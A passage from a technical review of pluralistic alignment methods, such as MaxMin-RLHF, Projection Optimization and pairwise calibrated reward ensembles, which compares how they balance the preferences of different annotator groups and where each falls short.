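MaxMin-RLHF first sorts annotators into groups. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best explains their choices. It then retrains each reward model on its own annotators' choices and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. During reinforcement learning, the method finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to raise that reward. Because the method averages each group's reward over many answers before taking the minimum, a language model can score well by giving varied answers that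 suit different groups.

In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 played annotators from two groups with different preferences. As one group grew, a pooled reward model stopped predicting the other group's choices:

| Ratio of group sizes | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
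| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 2 to 1, the pooled model was already no better than a coin toss for the smaller group. The next table shows how often the trained language models beat the starting model, for three pairs of groups. Each cell gives the win rates according to the first and second groups' preferences:

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
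| Single reward, 1 to 1 | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The smaller group did 10 to 15 points better with max-min training than with a pooled reward at 10 to 1. But the max-min method learned its groups from equal numbers of annotators, so the 1 to 1 row is a fairer comparison, and there the second group gains only 2 to 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, differences of that size could easily be chance. The larger group did no worse in any of the pairs, which suggests that the preferences didn't conflict much. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about cases where helping one group harms another.

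If one group dislikes every possible answer, it stays the worst-off whatever the language model does, so training on the minimum reward keeps optimizing tiny gains for that group and ignores everyone else. The groups' rewards also need a common zero. Otherwise, a group may look worst-off only because its reward model has a lower zero. If a small group's annotators are careless, the method may assign some of them to the wrong reward model and represent the preferences it was meant to protect less accurately.

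### Estimating welfare from limited data

Zhong and colleagues study what happens when the developer knows which group made each comparison but has only a limited number of comparisons. They assume that the groups' rewards depend on d known features of an answer, and that everything the groups disagree about lies in r shared dimensions. Comparisons from one group then help to learn the others' rewards. For M groups with n comparisons each, the loss of welfare is at most proportional to

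√((r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Learning each group's reward separately would put d in place of the first two terms. Ignoring constants, sharing therefore pays off once there are more than about r² log d groups. With three shared dimensions and 4,096 features, that is about 75.

The same rate holds for the average, the geometric mean and the minimum. Cousins warns that the geometric mean is hard to estimate when one group's utility is close to zero, but Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a constant C to every reward, large enough to keep all rewards away from zero. The constant doesn't affect the comparisons, but they acknowledge that it can change which policy scores highest.

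A larger constant C also makes the geometric mean easier to estimate. Suppose a policy gives two groups rewards of 0.9 and −0.8. An error of 0.01 in the second group's reward changes the geometric mean by about 0.013 with C = 1.1 and by 0.005 with C = 10. The guarantee doesn't refute Cousins's warning, because a larger constant makes the geometric mean easier to estimate partly by making it behave more like the average.

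Their method judges each policy by its least favorable plausible rewards, which can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a policy's estimated value is 0.60 ± 0.02 for a large group and 0.70 ± 0.20 for a small one. The pessimistic values are 0.58 and 0.50, so taking the minimum across groups counts the small group as worse off, although it's better off according to the best estimates. The method then favors answers whose value to the small group is well documented, and these may not be the answers its members like best. Collecting more preference comparisons from the small group would help more than changing the exponent.

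Zhong and colleagues tested the geometric mean in a simulation with 24 groups, three prompts and nine possible answers, but no language models. Their method lost less welfare than learning each group's reward separately. It also did better than pooling the groups' data, even when every group had equal weight, so unequal amounts of data weren't the main problem with pooling.

### Groups that exaggerate

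The guarantees assume that people answer honestly. Zhong and colleagues cite work from 2025 by Kleine Buening and colleagues showing that methods like theirs can reward dishonest answers. A small example shows how:

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

Under the minimum, B wins. If group 1 pretends that B is worth only 2 to it and C only 1, the minimums for A, B and C become 3, 2 and 1, and A wins. Group 1's utility rises from 6 to 10, and group 2's falls from 6 to 3. Group 1 can keep its true ranking of the answers and misreport only how strong its preferences are. The same lie also makes A win under the product of the two utilities.

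The average can also be manipulated. If everyone is honest, it selects A. But if group 2 pretends that A is worth 0 to it, A's average falls to 5 and B wins. So a group can gain by exaggerating under each of the three rules.

### One method for every exponent up to 1

Changing the exponent usually means training the language model again. *Projection Optimization*, from February 2025, avoids this by turning the power mean into a series of weighted sums. The developer first chooses a target, for example that the power mean of the groups' expected rewards should be at least c. For exponents up to 1, the reward combinations that meet the target form a convex set. The method then repeats three steps:

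1. Find the point in the target set nearest to the current rewards.
2. Use the direction toward that point as the weights of a weighted sum.
3. Find the best policy for that weighted sum, and average it with the earlier ones.

Suppose two groups currently have rewards of 1.5 and 0.2, and the target is a power mean of 1. The direction from the current rewards to the nearest point that meets the target determines each group's weight. With p = 1, both groups get equal weight. With p = 0, the nearest point is about (1.65, 0.61), so the second group gets 73% of the weight. With the minimum, the nearest point is (1.5, 1), so the second group gets all the weight. A developer who has already trained one language model for each reward can optimize each weighted sum without further training by combining those models' output probabilities.

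The part of the error that comes from stopping after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. But the method minimizes the distance to the target, which is equivalent to maximizing the power mean only if the target c is the highest value any policy can reach. Suppose the power mean is the minimum, the target is 10, and the possible rewards are (4, 4) and (3, 6). Their distances from the target are 8.5 and 8.1, so the method picks (3, 6), which has the lower minimum. With a target of 4, it picks (4, 4), so an unrealistically high target weakens the protection for the worst-off.

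The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor, so they concern objectives rather than groups of people. With p = 0.5 and equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, the method ended 0.015 from the target, compared with 0.078 and 0.103 for the two methods built for plain weighted sums. For harmlessness and humor, the better of those two did about as well, at 0.723 compared with 0.720. Training directly on the power mean did far worse in both cases. It required replacing negative rewards with zero, which probably left the optimizer without a signal.

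Projection had a higher minimum than max-min training on harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 compared with −0.135), but a lower one on harmlessness and humor (1.097 compared with 1.146).

*Projection Optimization* also lets each group have its own weights, exponent and target. One version looks for rewards that meet every group's target at once. In tests with two artificial groups, it came closer to doing so than a variant of max-min training in seven of ten cases. In this version, a group can pull the solution toward itself by exaggerating and setting a very high target.

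### Measuring power instead of preferences

A very low exponent can also apply to people's power rather than their preferences. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham propose that AI agents pursue a strongly inequality-averse measure of human power. Power here means a person's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, so the agent doesn't have to learn which goals each person has.

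This avoids some problems with rewards. A chance of achieving a goal has a natural zero, and nobody gains by exaggerating how much they want something. But someone has to decide which possible goals count, and the measure will neglect people whose goals are missing from the list. It also depends on a good model of what each person could do, which is much harder to test than a prediction of which answer they would choose.

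### Learning the exponent from past decisions

A developer who doesn't know which exponent to use could try to infer it from decisions that people already trust. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* assumes that we know everyone's utility for each option and which of two options a decision-maker preferred. If everyone's weight is also known, the number of decisions needed to learn the exponent grows only with the logarithm of d, the number of people, because the ranking of two options can reverse only a limited number of times as the exponent changes. If the weights are unknown, the number of decisions grows with d log d.

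Mistakes by the decision-maker increase the number further. If a share ρ of the decisions are wrong at random, the number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 4 for ρ = 25% and 25 for ρ = 40%.

These results show how the required number of decisions grows, but not how many are enough in practice. For 18 people with known weights and no mistakes, the formula requires about 4 million decisions to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the learned exponent's error rate is at most 10 percentage points higher than the best exponent's.

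Unknown weights also make decisions harder to interpret. Suppose an official prefers (4, 4) to (1, 9). With equal weights, this implies an exponent below 0.5. But an official who gives the first person more than 62.5% of the weight would make the same choice with an exponent of 1. The official's choice between (4, 4) and (9, 1) would help distinguish concern for the worse-off from favoritism toward the first person.

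The work includes a test based on a nonprofit that delivers donated food. Earlier research had estimated how 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipient organizations, valued hundreds of possible deliveries. The researchers simulated welfare judgments using an exponent p that they chose. Given noisy welfare values generated with p = 2.72, the method produced estimates that approached the true exponent as the data grew. Given only pairwise choices generated with p = −1.62, its estimates varied more. The researchers suggest that changing a negative exponent affects the choices less.

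That uncertainty matters little for predicting future decisions, since exponents that lead to the same choices predict equally well, but it matters more for learning what the decision-maker values. Either way, the method learns from past decisions, so if officials have long ignored a group, it will give that group a low weight and continue the neglect.

### A few policies for every exponent

Kim and colleagues build a short list of policies instead of choosing one exponent. For every exponent up to 1, at least one policy on the list achieves a fraction α of the best possible value.

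Their algorithm starts by finding the best policy for a very negative exponent. It then searches for the highest exponent at which this policy is still good enough, finds the best policy there, and repeats until it reaches p = 1. It doesn't have to check every exponent in between, because power means rise with p. If a policy's value at exponent a is at least α times the best value at a higher exponent b, the policy is good enough everywhere from a to b.

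The length of the list is at most proportional to

log κ / log(1/α)

where κ is the ratio of the highest possible reward to the lowest. For κ = 100, this is about 7 with α = 0.5 and 44 with α = 0.9. The number of people doesn't appear in the formula. But the rewards must be positive, and moving their zero changes κ, so the choice of zero affects the list as well.

In practice, the lists were much shorter. Besides the disaster relief simulation, Kim and colleagues studied a health program for mothers and children in India, in which health workers can call only a limited number of participants each week. The different rewards gave priority to different social groups. A list with one policy achieved at least 92.4% of the best value at every exponent they checked, a list of two achieved 98.2%, and a list of seven achieved nearly 100%. A single policy chosen at random achieved 47.9%.

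The search can take a lot of computation. Finding the four disaster-relief policies that together achieved 99.8% required solving the optimization problem for 43 exponents. A faster method solved it only four times, and its four policies achieved 92.1%. In these two settings, each optimization only required picking the best policy from an existing set. With a language model, it could require a full training run, so the faster method would be more realistic. The guarantee also depends on solving each problem well. In a simulated taxi service, where reinforcement learning was less reliable, a list of eight policies achieved 87%, while a list of three achieved 97%.

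A list shows the consequences for each group before anyone has to choose a policy. It doesn't determine who chooses, so a group with no say could still end up with the policy that serves it worst.

### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can also avoid merging people's preferences during training. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train an ensemble of reward models to be pairwise calibrated, meaning that for every pair of answers, the share of reward models that prefer the first equals the share of people who do. In the example with the paraphrase, a reward model with weight 60% that ranks the answers A, B, C and another with weight 40% that ranks them B, C, A together match every comparison exactly, whereas the single reward model got the comparison between A and B backwards.

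The method needs several people's votes on the same pair of answers, but not their identities or group memberships. A small ensemble can be enough. An ensemble that copied the preferences of k randomly chosen people would have an average squared error of at most 1/(4k) in its predicted shares, so 25 people would bring the typical error down to 10 percentage points or less. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard even for one prompt, so Halpern and colleagues add reward models one at a time, training each on the disagreement that the earlier ones don't capture. The resulting ensembles had lower calibration error than the best possible single reward model.

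The members of such an ensemble may not correspond to real groups. Suppose people split evenly on every pair among three answers. Half the people may rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, which makes B the natural compromise. Or half may rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, which makes A the compromise. An ensemble built from either pair of rankings would be perfectly calibrated, and the pooled votes can't be used to determine which pair is real. Applying the minimum to the members could therefore protect groups that don't exist.

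Halpern and colleagues show how to remove reward models that disagree with most people unusually often. This can filter out extreme views, but it could also remove a legitimate minority with unusual preferences. The guarantee about the remaining models is weak too. Even if the original typical error is only 1 percentage point, the method may remove models with up to a quarter of the total weight, and the guarantee then allows a typical error of 26 points.

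Once a developer has the ensemble, they can train a separate language model on each reward. A user can then see several answers, choose the model that suits them, or get an answer from a model picked at random according to the weights. This works well when people can receive different answers, but the developer still needs a rule for combining preferences when everyone must share one answer, such as a policy or a public statement.
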